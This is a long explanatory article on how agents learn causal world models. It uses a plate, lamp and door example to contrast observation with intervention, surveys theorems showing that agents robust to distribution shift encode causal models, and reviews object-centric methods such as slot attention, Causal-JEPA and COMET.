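# How reasoning agents learn a causal world model, and how far it carries them into unseen situations

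## What are a knowledge base, a state description and a causal world model?

A world model is an internal account of an environment that lets an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, predict the results of an action. It is a causal world model if its predictions stay correct when something overrides the environment's usual workings, as when a hand holds a door shut or a short circuit lights a lamp. Researchers study how an agent can learn such a model from experience, how it can store the model (as logical rules, a program or the weights of a neural network), and how much the model helps in situations the agent has never met. An agent that faced only the situations in its training would need just a list of what had worked, but to handle new ones it needs some account of what its surroundings consist of and what changes what.

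### Agents, observations and states

An agent is anything that acts on an environment and receives something back from it. The usual mathematical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lays out as follows. At each moment the environment is in some state s. The agent receives an observation o, such as an image or a grid of coloured cells, and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s' according to a transition function,

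P(s' | s, a),

which is the probability of arriving in s' after taking action a in state s. The word "Markov" means that the present state and action are enough for this prediction, so that nothing earlier would improve it.

The observation depends on the state through a separate distribution, P(o | s), and many states can produce the same observation. For example, a photograph of a ball in mid-air does not show which way the ball is moving. In Zhu's formulation the agent therefore chooses its actions from its whole history of observations and actions, not just the latest observation. Even an agent that can see the entire state may need this history, because it may not know the rules of its environment and past transitions are evidence about them. Keeping every observation forever is impractical, so an agent often maintains an internal summary called a belief state. The textbook chapter *Agents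 Situated in Environments* describes how the agent updates this summary from each new stimulus and consults it when it acts.

Zhu also separates the environment from the task. A kitchen has the same transition function whether the task is to find a cup or mop the floor; only the reward differs.

The state is how things really are, and a state description is how the agent writes that down, in terms of objects, their properties and the relations between them. It consists of predicates, which are statements about objects that are true or false in a given state, such as "the door is open". An early example is *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a planning program for a robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes. Its state description was a set of logical sentences, such as AT(B, b) for "box B is at place b" and ATR(a) for "the robot is at a". An action such as pushing a box had a precondition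 (box and robot must be in the same place), a list of sentences to delete and a list of sentences to add. Any sentence on neither list stayed as it was. An earlier system by Cordell Green lacked this convention, so it might have to prove after every step the robot took that a given box had not moved.

Someone or something has to choose the vocabulary. The textbook chapter *Propositional Definite Clauses* describes a house with switches, wires and lamps. It leaves out the colour of the wires, and also the voltage, because the reasoning about which switch lights which lamp is the same at 12 volts as at 120. A good description has no more detail than the questions require, and uses only distinctions the agent can get information about. The chapter also points out that only the human designer knows what the computer's symbols mean, for example that "up_s2" is true when a certain switch is up.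 Tying each symbol to something the agent can detect in its observations is called grounding. In the house example, a person does this by typing in the switch positions.

### Facts, rules and what follows from them

A knowledge base is a store of facts and general rules from which further conclusions can be derived. McCarthy (1958), in *Programs with Common Sense*, gave an example that still serves. Among the facts are at(I, desk) and at(desk, home): I am at my desk, and my desk is at home. Among the rules is

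at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z),

or, in words, if x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. Put "I" for x, "desk" for y and "home" for z, and out comes at(I, home), which nobody had entered. McCarthy proposed to say that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself a sufficiently wide class of such immediate consequences.

Each step of the reasoning uses modus ponens, which means that once every condition of a rule holds, its conclusion holds too. Long chains only repeat this step. In the textbook's example of a house, the knowledge base contains the facts that power comes in from outside and that a circuit breaker works, along with the observation that switch 3 is up. Applying four rules in turn shows that power reaches a first wire from outside, passes through the breaker and then the switch, and reaches lamp 2. It follows from a fifth rule that lamp 2 is lit, because it is a working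 lamp with power. If a user asks whether "l6" is a lamp, the answer is "no", but this means only that the conclusion does not follow from the knowledge base, which contains nothing about l6.

The procedure for drawing conclusions isn't specific to lamps, so it would also work on a knowledge base about airports. Some researchers want learning agents to separate knowledge from inference in this way. But a rule can be true of everything anyone has observed and still give the wrong answer about what will happen when an agent acts.

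### The plate, the lamp and the door

Picture a room with a lamp, a door and a pressure plate hidden under the floor. Something outside the agent presses the plate half the time. A pressed plate always lights the lamp, and it opens the door with probability 0.9, because the catch sometimes sticks. When the plate is not pressed, the lamp is dark and the door is shut. Only three combinations ever occur:

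| Plate | Lamp | Door | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| pressed | lit | open | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |
| pressed | lit | shut | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| not pressed | dark | shut | 0.5 |

An agent that watches the room learns that a lit lamp is an excellent sign of an open door. The lamp is lit in the top two rows, which have a total probability of 0.5, and the door is open in 0.45 of that:

P(open | lit) = 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

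Now the agent wants to get through the door and wires the lamp to a battery. The lamp is lit for certain, but the plate is under the floor as before, and whatever presses it still does so half the time. The door opens when the plate is pressed and the catch gives way:

P(open | do(lit)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45.

The notation do(X = x) stands for an intervention, which sets a variable from outside and overrides the mechanism that normally determines its value. If the agent unscrews the bulb, the chance that the door is open is again 0.45. Lighting the lamp has no effect on the door, although the chance that the door is open is 0.9 when the agent observes a lit lamp and zero when it observes a dark one.

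A knowledge base can go wrong in the same way. The rule "if the lamp is lit, the plate is pressed" has no exceptions in the table. But if an agent lights the lamp with its battery, adds "the lamp is lit" to its facts and applies the rule, it will validly deduce that the plate is pressed and be wrong half the time.

A Bayesian network is one way to write down a model of the room. It consists of a set of variables, a graph of arrows between them without cycles, and for each variable its probabilities given its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. Multiplying these together gives the probability of any complete state of affairs. In the room, arrows run from plate to lamp and from plate to door:

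P(plate, lamp, door) = P(plate) × P(lamp | plate) × P(door | plate).

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, call such a network causal if one formula, the truncated factorisation, gives the right result for every intervention. Write v for a complete assignment of values, x for the values that the intervention imposes, and pa_i for the values of the parents of V_i. Then

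P(v | do(x)) = the product of P(v_i | pa_i) over every variable V_i that the intervention does not set,

provided that v agrees with x; otherwise the probability is 0. In practice one crosses out the factor for whatever was set by force and leaves the rest alone. For do(lit) the factor P(lamp | plate) goes, and P(plate) × P(door | plate) remains. Adding up over the two positions of the plate gives 0.45 again.

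The word "causal" matters in that definition because two rooms can produce the same observations but respond differently to an intervention. Suppose an electrician had built the room differently, so that the plate lights the lamp and a light sensor above the door opens it nine times in ten when the lamp is on. The arrows now run from plate to lamp to door. The table is identical, yet in this room lighting the lamp with a battery opens the door with probability 0.9. Someone who recorded all three variables for a year without touching anything could not tell from the records which room it was. Causal inference therefore needs assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) say in their overview, *Causal Inference*. Poole and Mackworth (2023) give the example of rain and mud. A model with an arrow from mud to rain can describe the statistics perfectly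 well, but making mud does not bring on rain.

An agent's own actions are interventions, so a transition function that is correct for every available action captures the causal effects of those actions. It may not capture the effects of other interventions. If the agent in the first room can only walk about and look, a model that predicts the door from the lamp does as well in training as one that predicts it from the plate, but their predictions will differ when somebody changes the bulb.

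### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, distinguish questions about seeing, doing and imagining. "How likely is the door to be open, given that the lamp is lit?" is about seeing, and "How likely is it to be open if I light the lamp?" is about doing. Imagining concerns what would have happened had things gone otherwise, given what did happen. Suppose the agent found the lamp dark and the door shut. Would the door have been open at that moment if someone had wired the lamp to a battery? The probability is 0, because the dark lamp shows that the plate was not pressed, and the battery would not have pressed it. On a new occasion, the same intervention gives a probability of 0.45.

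Such questions, known as counterfactuals, need a more detailed model than a causal Bayesian network. Bareinboim and colleagues use a structural causal model, in which each variable gets its value from a function, called a mechanism, of its direct causes and some background variables. All the randomness comes from the background variables. In the room, these are whatever presses the plate and whether the catch sticks, and together they determine everything else. To answer a counterfactual, one keeps only the background settings that fit what was observed, replaces the mechanism of the variable in question, and works out the rest. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Causal Models* explains that the order matters. Intervening after an observation is counterfactual reasoning because the intervention could make the observation no longer true, just as the battery would light the lamp that was observed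 to be dark.

A medical example by Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the three answers can differ. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Most of these also have high blood pressure, and doctors tend to give a certain drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug kills every patient without resistance, yet 74% of the patients who took it survived, compared with 32% of those who did not, because most of the patients who took it were resistant. Although these rates make the drug look beneficial, giving it to everyone would leave 25% alive, while giving it to no one would leave 40%. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived had they taken the drug. No experiment could measure that last figure directly, because those patients can't be brought back and treated. The figures are exact only because the example specifies its mechanisms,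 which a real hospital's records do not.

### Where the ideas come from

These ideas developed separately. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik, in *The Nature of Explanation*, described the nervous system as a calculating machine that can model external events, which lets an organism anticipate them. McCarthy's "advice taker", a program he proposed in 1958, put knowledge into logical sentences, and by 1970 Nilsson and Fikes were calling a set of such sentences a "world model". Handcrafted models did not scale to realistic settings. By the late 1980s, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Richard Sutton instead had the agent learn the model. In *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991), the agent keeps updating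 a model of its actions' effects and plans with it even though it is often incorrect. The idea behind the do-operator came from economics. Bareinboim and colleagues recount that in 1943 Trygve Haavelmo represented interventions by modifying equations, and that the computer scientist Judea Pearl connected this with graphs after seeing a slide in a 1991 lecture by Peter Spirtes. Today "world model" has several senses. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) observes that in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward, it means learned transitions used to look ahead, while in computer vision it often means a video generator, which researchers may judge by how its frames look. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) adds a looser sense, regularities inside a network that has no separate model of the dynamics to run.

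### Kinds of unseen situation

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent is trained on and those it is tested on. A case is out-of-distribution if the training distribution would rarely or never produce it. Both terms cover situations that make quite different demands on an agent.

- **A new starting state.** The agent has always begun outside the room and now wakes up inside it. The true transition function is the same as ever. What may be missing is any experience of this part of it.
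- **A new combination of familiar parts.** The agent knows plates that open doors and keys that open chests, and now meets a plate that opens a chest with a key in it. Rules with variables are useful here, since McCarthy's rule about "at" holds for any three things, including three that the agent never saw together.
- **A larger or longer problem.** After training on three doors in a row, the agent faces thirty. Small errors add up: if each one-step prediction is right 99 times in 100, independently of the others, a forecast of a hundred steps is right throughout only about 37 times in 100.
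- **A changed mechanism.** The catch rusts, and a pressed plate now opens the door three times in ten. In the causal network exactly one factor changes, P(door | plate). With the new value in place, P(open | lit) falls to 0.3 and P(open | do(lit)) to 0.15, and the agent has nothing else to relearn.
- **A new goal.** The agent must now keep the door shut. The room is the same and so is the model; only the plan is out of date. An agent that stored nothing but the actions that used to earn a reward has to start again.
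- **New kinds of object.** There is a magnet on the floor, and the agent has never come across one.

Real cases mix these. A new video game level may have a longer route, an unfamiliar object and a different goal.

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changed environments must have learned an approximate causal model. They treat changes in the starting conditions or the transition function as interventions, but put changes of goal in a separate class that their proof does not cover. They also note that a change in the set of variables is not naturally an intervention. The truncated factorisation therefore doesn't help with the magnet until the agent has added magnets to its state description and learned how they affect the catch.

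## Must an agent that copes with change have a causal world model?

A causal model would help an agent in the room with the lamp and the door, but the agent may not need one. It might get by on good habits, or on a network trained in a great many rooms. The "good regulator theorem", which Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published in 1970, establishes only that some best regulator is a fixed function of the system's state, as Richens and Everitt point out. A thermostat jammed at one setting is also a fixed function of the state, so the theorem does not prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it, although people often read it that way.

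The proof is about how much an outsider could learn about an environment just from the decisions of an agent that chooses well across a large family of changed versions of it. If those decisions determine the whole causal model, then the agent must have acquired that information in some form, whatever its architecture.

### A bet on the door

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal Bayesian network with two extra kinds of variable, decision and utility. The agent sets the probabilities of a decision variable by choosing a policy, which is a rule that gives a decision for each thing the agent might observe. A utility variable measures how good the outcome is. The agent's regret is the expected utility of the best policy minus the expected utility of the agent's own policy.

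Suppose the agent in the room chooses between two bets. One pays 1 if the door is open. The other is a lottery ticket that pays 1 with known probability q. The agent may see the lamp before it chooses, but not the plate or the door.

The theorem needs two assumptions about the task. First, the decision must not affect anything in the environment that matters to the score, just as betting on a door does not open it. Second, the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, because if the ticket always won, the agent could take it every time without knowing anything about doors.

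The changes that the agent must cope with are local interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as fixing the lamp at "lit", swapping lit and dark, or moving an object two cells to the left. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with stated probabilities. The ticket's rule, "force a win with probability q, otherwise force a loss", is a mixture. Rules that depend on other variables are excluded because identifying which of them make sense would require knowing the causal graph, which the proof is meant to recover. For example, "make the lamp copy the door" makes no sense in a room where the lamp already controls the door, because the causes would run in a circle.

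If we offer a perfect agent tickets at different odds, it prefers the ticket when q is above a certain value. The table gives this switching point for the room as first described and for the electrician's version.

| What the agent knows | Plate works the door | Lamp works the door |
|---|---|---|
| It sees the lamp lit; nobody has interfered | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| It sees the lamp dark; nobody has interfered | 0 | 0 |
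| Someone has wired the lamp on | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Someone has removed the bulb | 0.45 | 0 |
| Someone holds the plate down and has removed the bulb | 0.9 | 0 |
| Someone holds the plate up and has wired the lamp on | 0 | 0.9 |

The first two rows must be the same for both rooms, because the rooms produce the same records when undisturbed. The other rows differ. In the first room, the switching point stays at 0.45 whether the lamp is set on or off by hand, so the lamp has no effect on the door. While the lamp is controlled, the switching point is 0.9 with the plate held down and 0 with it held up, which gives the door's mechanism. The 0.45 must then be 0.9 times the chance that the plate is pressed, so that chance is 0.5. The lamp's mechanism can also be worked out. The agent gives the door no chance when it sees a dark lamp, so a pressed plate must always light the lamp. The lamp must also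 never light without the plate, because otherwise the switching point for a lit lamp would be below 0.9. An outsider who has never been in the room now has the complete model, including the plate, which the agent never saw.

The general proof does the same with mixtures of interventions. It takes two interventions under which the agent makes different decisions and applies the first with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The expected utility of each decision is linear in q, so in the simple two-decision case the lines cross exactly once. The outsider knows the utility function, so they can solve for the one unknown probability from the value of q at which the agent switches decisions. The procedure starts with the direct causes of the utility and works back through their causes until it has covered everything upstream. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents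 learn causal world model*, gives the same induction as the intuition behind the result: to keep control of the utility under disturbance, an agent has to account for whatever influences the utility, then for whatever influences those influences, and so on.

Theorem 1 covers perfect agents. For almost all tasks that meet the two assumptions, the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility. "Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, which have zero chance of occurring if the environment's probabilities are drawn at random. For example, a variable might alter only the spread of the agent's winnings and never their average, so it would never change the best decision and no policy would reveal it.

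Theorem 2 covers imperfect agents. Suppose the agent's regret can reach 0.05. After someone wires the lamp on, the agent may switch bets anywhere between 0.40 and 0.50, because choosing the worse bet in that range adds at most 0.05 to its regret. The outsider's estimate is off by a similar amount, and the error grows in proportion to the regret as long as the regret is small. The outsider can also miss weak causes altogether. If lighting the lamp raised the door's chances from 0.45 to 0.47, this agent could ignore the effect and keep its regret within 0.05.

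Theorem 3 proves the converse. Anyone who has the causal model can work out the best policy for any of these changes, and small errors in the model lead to proportionally small regret. Together, the theorems show that an agent that can cope with local interventions has the same information as one with an approximate causal model.

Richens and Everitt also ran the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two hidden two-valued variables. The program was given the utility function, the list of variables and what the agent did under each change, but not the variables' values. From this it reconstructed the arrows between the variables and their joint probabilities. The researchers then plotted the errors in both against the regret they allowed the agent, with random guessing as a comparison. The experiment shows that the proof works as a method, though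 these environments were even smaller than the lamp room.

The theorem implies that no learning algorithm, however large its network, can produce an agent that places all the bets in the table correctly if it learns only from records of the undisturbed room. Such an agent must be able to tell the two rooms apart, and those records are not enough to do that. The algorithm also needs interventions, data from changed rooms, or some assumption about how causes behave. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of transferring what was learned to new conditions.

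### Many goals in one environment

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The environment has finitely many states, which the agent sees in full, at least two actions, and a transition function that does not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal specifies certain states or actions and when they must occur: now, at the next step, or eventually. Goals can be combined into sequences, and a single goal can allow several alternative sequences, any one of which is enough. The paper's example is a maintenance robot that must either carry out a series of repair steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

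Two numbers describe how good the agent is. The goal depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in a row that it can handle. The failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short of the best policy. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best policy would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

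The theorem says that the policy of such an agent fixes an estimate of every transition probability P, and that the estimate is wrong by at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent that succeeds as often as the best policy (δ = 0), the bound is 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. Greater depth can make up for a poor success rate, since an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy (δ = 0.9) also has a bound of 0.07 if it maintains that rate to depth 1,001.

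The proof again uses the point where the agent switches. Suppose the agent itself steps on the plate ten times, stepping off after each press. With its first action, it must commit to either "the door will open at most r times" or "the door will open more than r times". Each press has a 0.9 probability of opening the door. When r is 8, the best agent chooses "more than 8", because the probability of nine or ten openings is 0.74. When r is 9, it chooses "at most 9", because the probability of ten openings is only 0.35. An outsider who sees the agent switch between these two values of r can conclude that the probability of a press opening the door is between 0.84 and 0.93. More presses narrow the range.

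The theorem does not apply to agents with only immediate goals. If a goal must be achieved at the next step, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve it, so any probabilities that rank the actions the same way are good enough. An agent that wants the door open now will step on the plate whether that works 90% of the time or 20%, provided that nothing else works better. Richens and colleagues prove that we cannot infer anything about the size of the transition probabilities from the policy of a perfect agent of this kind.

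The agent may also fail to learn rare transitions. Suppose that stepping on the plate breaks it one time in a thousand. At depth 101 with no failures, the bound on the error is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability of breaking, so the agent may treat the plate as unbreakable and still meet the standard. A longer horizon or a higher success rate forces it to learn rarer events, but at any finite depth some are rare enough to miss. This is a problem for anyone hoping to extract the model as a safety check, because the rare events may be the ones they care about.

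The second result also yields less than the first. It recovers a transition function, which need not contain the causal relations between things that change together. Suppose the state consists of the lamp and the door, and pressing the plate is the only action that affects them. The transition function records how often a press leaves the lamp lit and the door open, which is the same in both versions of the room. If the agent could also wire the lamp on, the transition function would include the effect of that action and would differ between the two versions. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

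The experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The researchers trained agents on records of random behaviour, with longer records for the better agents, and then recovered the transition function by querying each agent. Every agent failed completely on some goals (δ = 1), so the theorem gives no useful bound on the recovered model's error. The average error was still low, and it shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem gives for agents that do meet its standard. This is encouraging for the method, since hardly any real agent fails equally often on every goal.

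### Relaxing the assumptions

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment excludes most of what agents do. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which occupies a lane and so alters the behaviour of other drivers. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that the causal result still holds when the agent's actions change the conditions that determine its score. They also give an algorithm that extracts the causal knowledge from perfect policies and can use anything the investigator already knows about the causes.

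The 2025 theorem assumed agents that never act at random and see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions, as long as the failure rate is below one half. The limit comes from the either-or goals, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two options gets at least half the best possible success rate without knowing anything, even though its choices carry no information.

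The theorem holds without full observation, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals concern the real states, not what the agent sees, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it happens to have made the required number of attempts, and it may reach its goal without noticing. Only the first choice requires knowledge of the world. If the goals were about observations instead, an agent that could see nothing would not need to know anything about the world behind them. This extension therefore depends heavily on judging success by the real states, and it has little bearing on an agent that must judge its own success.

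Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst case with an average over many tests. Each test is a bet on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If the event has probability p, write m for the distance between p and one half. An agent that takes the worse side with probability w then loses a fraction

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

of the success it could have had. On the door behind a lit lamp, m is 0.4 and always betting the wrong way loses 89%. With the lamp wired on, p is 0.45, m is 0.05, and the wrong side loses only 18%. Low average regret therefore forces an agent to get the lopsided bets right, and it reveals much less about the close ones.

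Even a perfect record on such bets shows only whether each probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves that two partially observed environments can have different probabilities even when the same bet is best in both on every test. To recover the probabilities themselves, one has to offer the bet against lotteries with various known odds, as in the lamp room. With ten evenly spaced odds and no regret, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.05.

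Nayebi's results also limit what we can infer from an agent's low regret. We can infer the effects of the agent's own actions but not, in general, counterfactuals. For example, two buttons might each open a door half the time, either on the same occasions or on opposite ones. An agent that presses one button per occasion can choose as well as possible without knowing which is the case, so we can't tell from its choices whether the other button would have worked.

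The uniform failure rate is another difficulty. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove that an imperfect agent of a common type, whose action depends only on the present state and the goal, cannot keep any failure rate below 1 over goals of unlimited depth. Its shortfalls multiply, so an agent that does nine-tenths as well as the best policy on one errand does less than half as well on seven in a row. Lu and colleagues therefore require competence only on goals that depend on a single transition, and draw conclusions about that transition alone. If the agent never fails, their bound on the error at depth n is 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.04 at depth 11, where the earlier theorem gave up to 0.22. A web agent might then have a certified model of the checkout page and a poor one of everything else. However, the procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can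 only check an agent against a world that is already known.

### When nobody announces the change

In the first theorem, the agent knows which change has taken place. Richens and Everitt compare the agent to a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment and must make good decisions at once, without experimenting. Knowing the change is an unusual advantage, and the result might depend on it.

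Knowing what has changed makes the task easier, so the harder task, where the agent isn't told, requires at least the same knowledge. An agent that copes without being told could be given the information and ignore it, and the theorem would then apply. This argument is sound, but it covers only agents that do cope, and sometimes none can. Suppose the agent sees a lit lamp and doesn't know whether someone has wired it to stay on. The door is worth 0.9 in one case and 0.45 in the other. If the ticket's odds are 0.675, either choice gives up 0.225 in one of the two cases. No agent can guarantee low regret in both, so the theorem doesn't apply even to an agent that does as well as possible.

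Such an agent can estimate which change has occurred. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has wired the lamp to stay on, then the door is worth 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, when the lamp is lit. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses this idea for planning. The agent maintains a joint belief about the state of the environment and the change it has undergone, with each change written as an intervention on a causal model. The method shows how a causal model can help under unannounced changes, but the agent is given the model from the start, so this is not evidence that agents must acquire one.

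In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what is necessary in this harder setting. They prove that if a good agent is likely to reach the same state in two environments but must act differently there in each, a policy that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that tells them apart. If its memory also holds enough to predict the value of suitable one-step test goals, one can decode the local effects of the agent's actions from that memory.

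They tested this in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in a fork with a goal up one arm or down the other. In half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find out only by trying one. A network without memory succeeded 19% of the time. Committing to either arm would have raised that to 50%, but the network often moved back and forth at the fork until time ran out. A network that received the last few states and actions succeeded 88% of the time, and two recurrent networks, which carry a memory from step to step, succeeded 75% and 78% of the time. When the input included whether the controls were swapped, a memoryless network always succeeded, but a recurrent network succeeded only 78% of the time. The recurrent networks' failures may therefore be due more to training than to missing information.

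When the agents first reached the fork, a simple classifier could not determine from any agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped, since nothing had yet revealed it. After they had tried an arm and returned, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for the agents with memory and 50% of the time for the one without. The experiment fits the theorem well, but it tests for one bit of information in a world the researchers designed to require it.

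Some changes are not interventions. Suppose people send for the agent only when they have found the door shut. Every lit lamp it sees now goes with a shut door, although the plate, lamp and door work as before. Richens and Everitt list this kind of selection bias among the changes that interventions do not naturally represent. Their theorem requires the agent to cope only with changes that are interventions. Selection bias matters more for the converse, that an agent with a correct causal model can cope with change, because such a model no longer guarantees good decisions when someone has selected the cases the agent meets.

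The premise is also very demanding, because it requires the agent to cope with local interventions on every variable in the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes has learned part of the causal model, but their theorems do not establish which part.

### Is the model really in the agent?

In these theorems, an agent "contains a model" if someone with unlimited access to its decisions could calculate the model from them. A huge table that lists the right bet for every change and every set of odds would meet this definition. It would pass every test in the lamp room, and an outsider could reconstruct the plate, the lamp and the door from it, yet nothing in it would represent a plate or compute a consequence. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the policy encodes a world model, but leaves open whether the agent uses one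 to plan or what it can be said to know. A real agent has limited storage and limited experience, which makes a compact model more plausible than a table, but this argument is not part of the theorems. Finding out what a network computes requires experiments on its internals.

Rodney Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) makes the best-known case against world models. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, Brooks held that all intelligent behaviour can come from a loop of sensing and acting, without explicit representations. This view has considerable practical appeal because accurate models of real systems are hard to learn, and an agent that plans with a model is limited by the model's errors. Richens and colleagues grant that the success of agents trained without an explicit model, across many tasks, has largely supported this view.

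They reply that such agents have not avoided the difficulty of learning a model. If an agent reliably achieves a wide range of goals that take many steps, the transition probabilities can be worked out from its policy, so training it was at least as hard as learning those probabilities. They argue that this removes a main reason for avoiding explicit models, and favours building one that people can inspect and plan with.

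The reply undermines the hope of getting general competence without learning how the world behaves. It is much weaker against Brooks's claim about design, because a policy can determine a model without explicitly representing it. The theorems also apply to a particular kind of task, in which the agent must commit itself before it can see how things turn out. A robot that can look at the door before it decides doesn't need the figure of 0.9. Nayebi notes more generally that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its goals never test. How much of a world model an agent needs therefore depends on how often it has to act before it can look, and on how much the world may have changed in the meantime.

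## How does an agent turn raw observations into a state description?

The theorems about causal models start with a list of variables, such as plate, lamp and door. An agent with a camera instead receives a grid of numbers for each frame, and no single number represents whether the door is open. A person can supply the variables, as in the textbook's house of switches and lamps, but an agent that meets new kinds of object has to construct some of them itself.

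### What ties a symbol to the world?

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains one unknown string using other unknown strings, so the reader never learns what any of them means. A knowledge base about lamps has the same defect, because every deduction remains valid if we rename "lit" and "power" to "g17" and "g18" throughout.

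Harnad thought that the usual reply, connecting the program to a camera, understated the difficulty of picking out the things that the symbols refer to. An exact copy of the image on the retina is enough to tell two horses apart, but not to tell whether something is a horse, because there is no sharp boundary between images of horses, mules and donkeys. Identifying a horse takes a detector, usually a learned one, that keeps only the features that distinguish horses from things they might be confused with. A symbol can then name the detector's output, and further symbols can combine these names. Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural way to learn the detectors.

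*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes Harnad's question as how a system's symbols could be meaningful in themselves, regardless of how an outsider interprets them. To get through a door, an agent only needs a weaker property: its symbol "open" has to be true when the door is open and false when it is shut.

A detector can pick out almost anything, including the pattern on the wallpaper, so the agent also has to choose which distinctions to keep. It can safely treat two states as the same if every action has the same consequences in both, as far as the description records consequences. Write φ(s) for the description of state s. Whenever φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), we want

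P(φ(s') = z | s₁, a) = P(φ(s') = z | s₂, a)

for every action a and every possible next description z. The description must also keep any distinction that the agent's goals depend on. Wallpaper can go. The state of the door's catch has to stay, because a rusty catch makes a pressed plate less likely to open the door. This condition says when a description is good enough, but an agent that doesn't yet know the effects of its actions can't simply look up the answer.

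### Splitting a scene into objects

One approach is to assume that the world consists of objects and have a network find them. In slot attention, a network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors and divides these vectors among a fixed number of "slots", which are also vectors. It then updates each slot to fit its share of the features, and repeats the process. Ideally, each slot ends up representing one object, although nobody has labelled any objects. For video, the slots for each frame start from those of the previous frame, so that each slot keeps following the same object.

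A model that represents a scene as objects may still not learn how they affect each other. It can predict a rolling ball quite well from the ball's past positions alone until the ball hits something. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) therefore hides some of the objects during training. The network is given a hidden object only in the earliest frame, to identify it, and has to infer the rest of its path from the other objects. It also predicts every object's future. Both predictions are slot vectors rather than pixels, so the network doesn't have to reconstruct the image.

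They tested this on CLEVRER, a set of synthetic videos of interacting objects with questions about them. With seven slots, hiding four objects in training raised accuracy on counterfactual questions from 47.7% to 68.8%. With a different network for finding the objects, hiding two worked best, and hiding four gave lower accuracy (34.1%) than hiding none (41.1%). The method thus depends on how good the slots are.

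In Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a block into position, a model that used 196 image patches succeeded 91.3% of the time. Causal-JEPA succeeded 88.7% of the time with about 1% as many input numbers, and planning 50 attempts took 673 seconds instead of 5,763. Most of the detail in the patches was evidently unnecessary for pushing a block. But when the researchers gave object slots to the patch-based model's predictor, success fell to 60.7%, so object slots alone did not account for Causal-JEPA's performance.

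The word "causal" in the method's name overstates what the method does. Nam and colleagues use it for predictive relations that remain stable when objects are hidden, and they do not claim to identify true causes. In the room with the plate under the floor, a network will learn to predict the door from the lamp if we hide the door from it. But hiding an object from the network does not change anything in the room the way unscrewing the lamp's bulb would, so the network learns nothing about what a battery would do.

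In the video game Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) describe an agent with a perfect score that had come to rely on the paddle. When they hid the opponent, which should make the game easier, the agent moved the wrong way and missed the ball. An agent can make this mistake even if its state description lists the paddle and ball as separate objects.

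Some of what an agent needs to know, such as a ball's speed, isn't visible as an object. Dillies and colleagues' program, COMET, detects the objects in each frame and then searches for equations that link their properties to the game's memory. It might find that the ball's height is the value of one memory cell minus 14, and that this value changes at each step by the value of a second cell, which holds the ball's vertical speed. Most agents can't read their environment's memory and must work out the speed from several frames. Even with access to the memory, COMET concluded from one human game of about 8,000 steps that the opponent's paddle moves at the ball's speed. The paddle actually moves towards the ball, but the false rule is simpler and nearly always fits.

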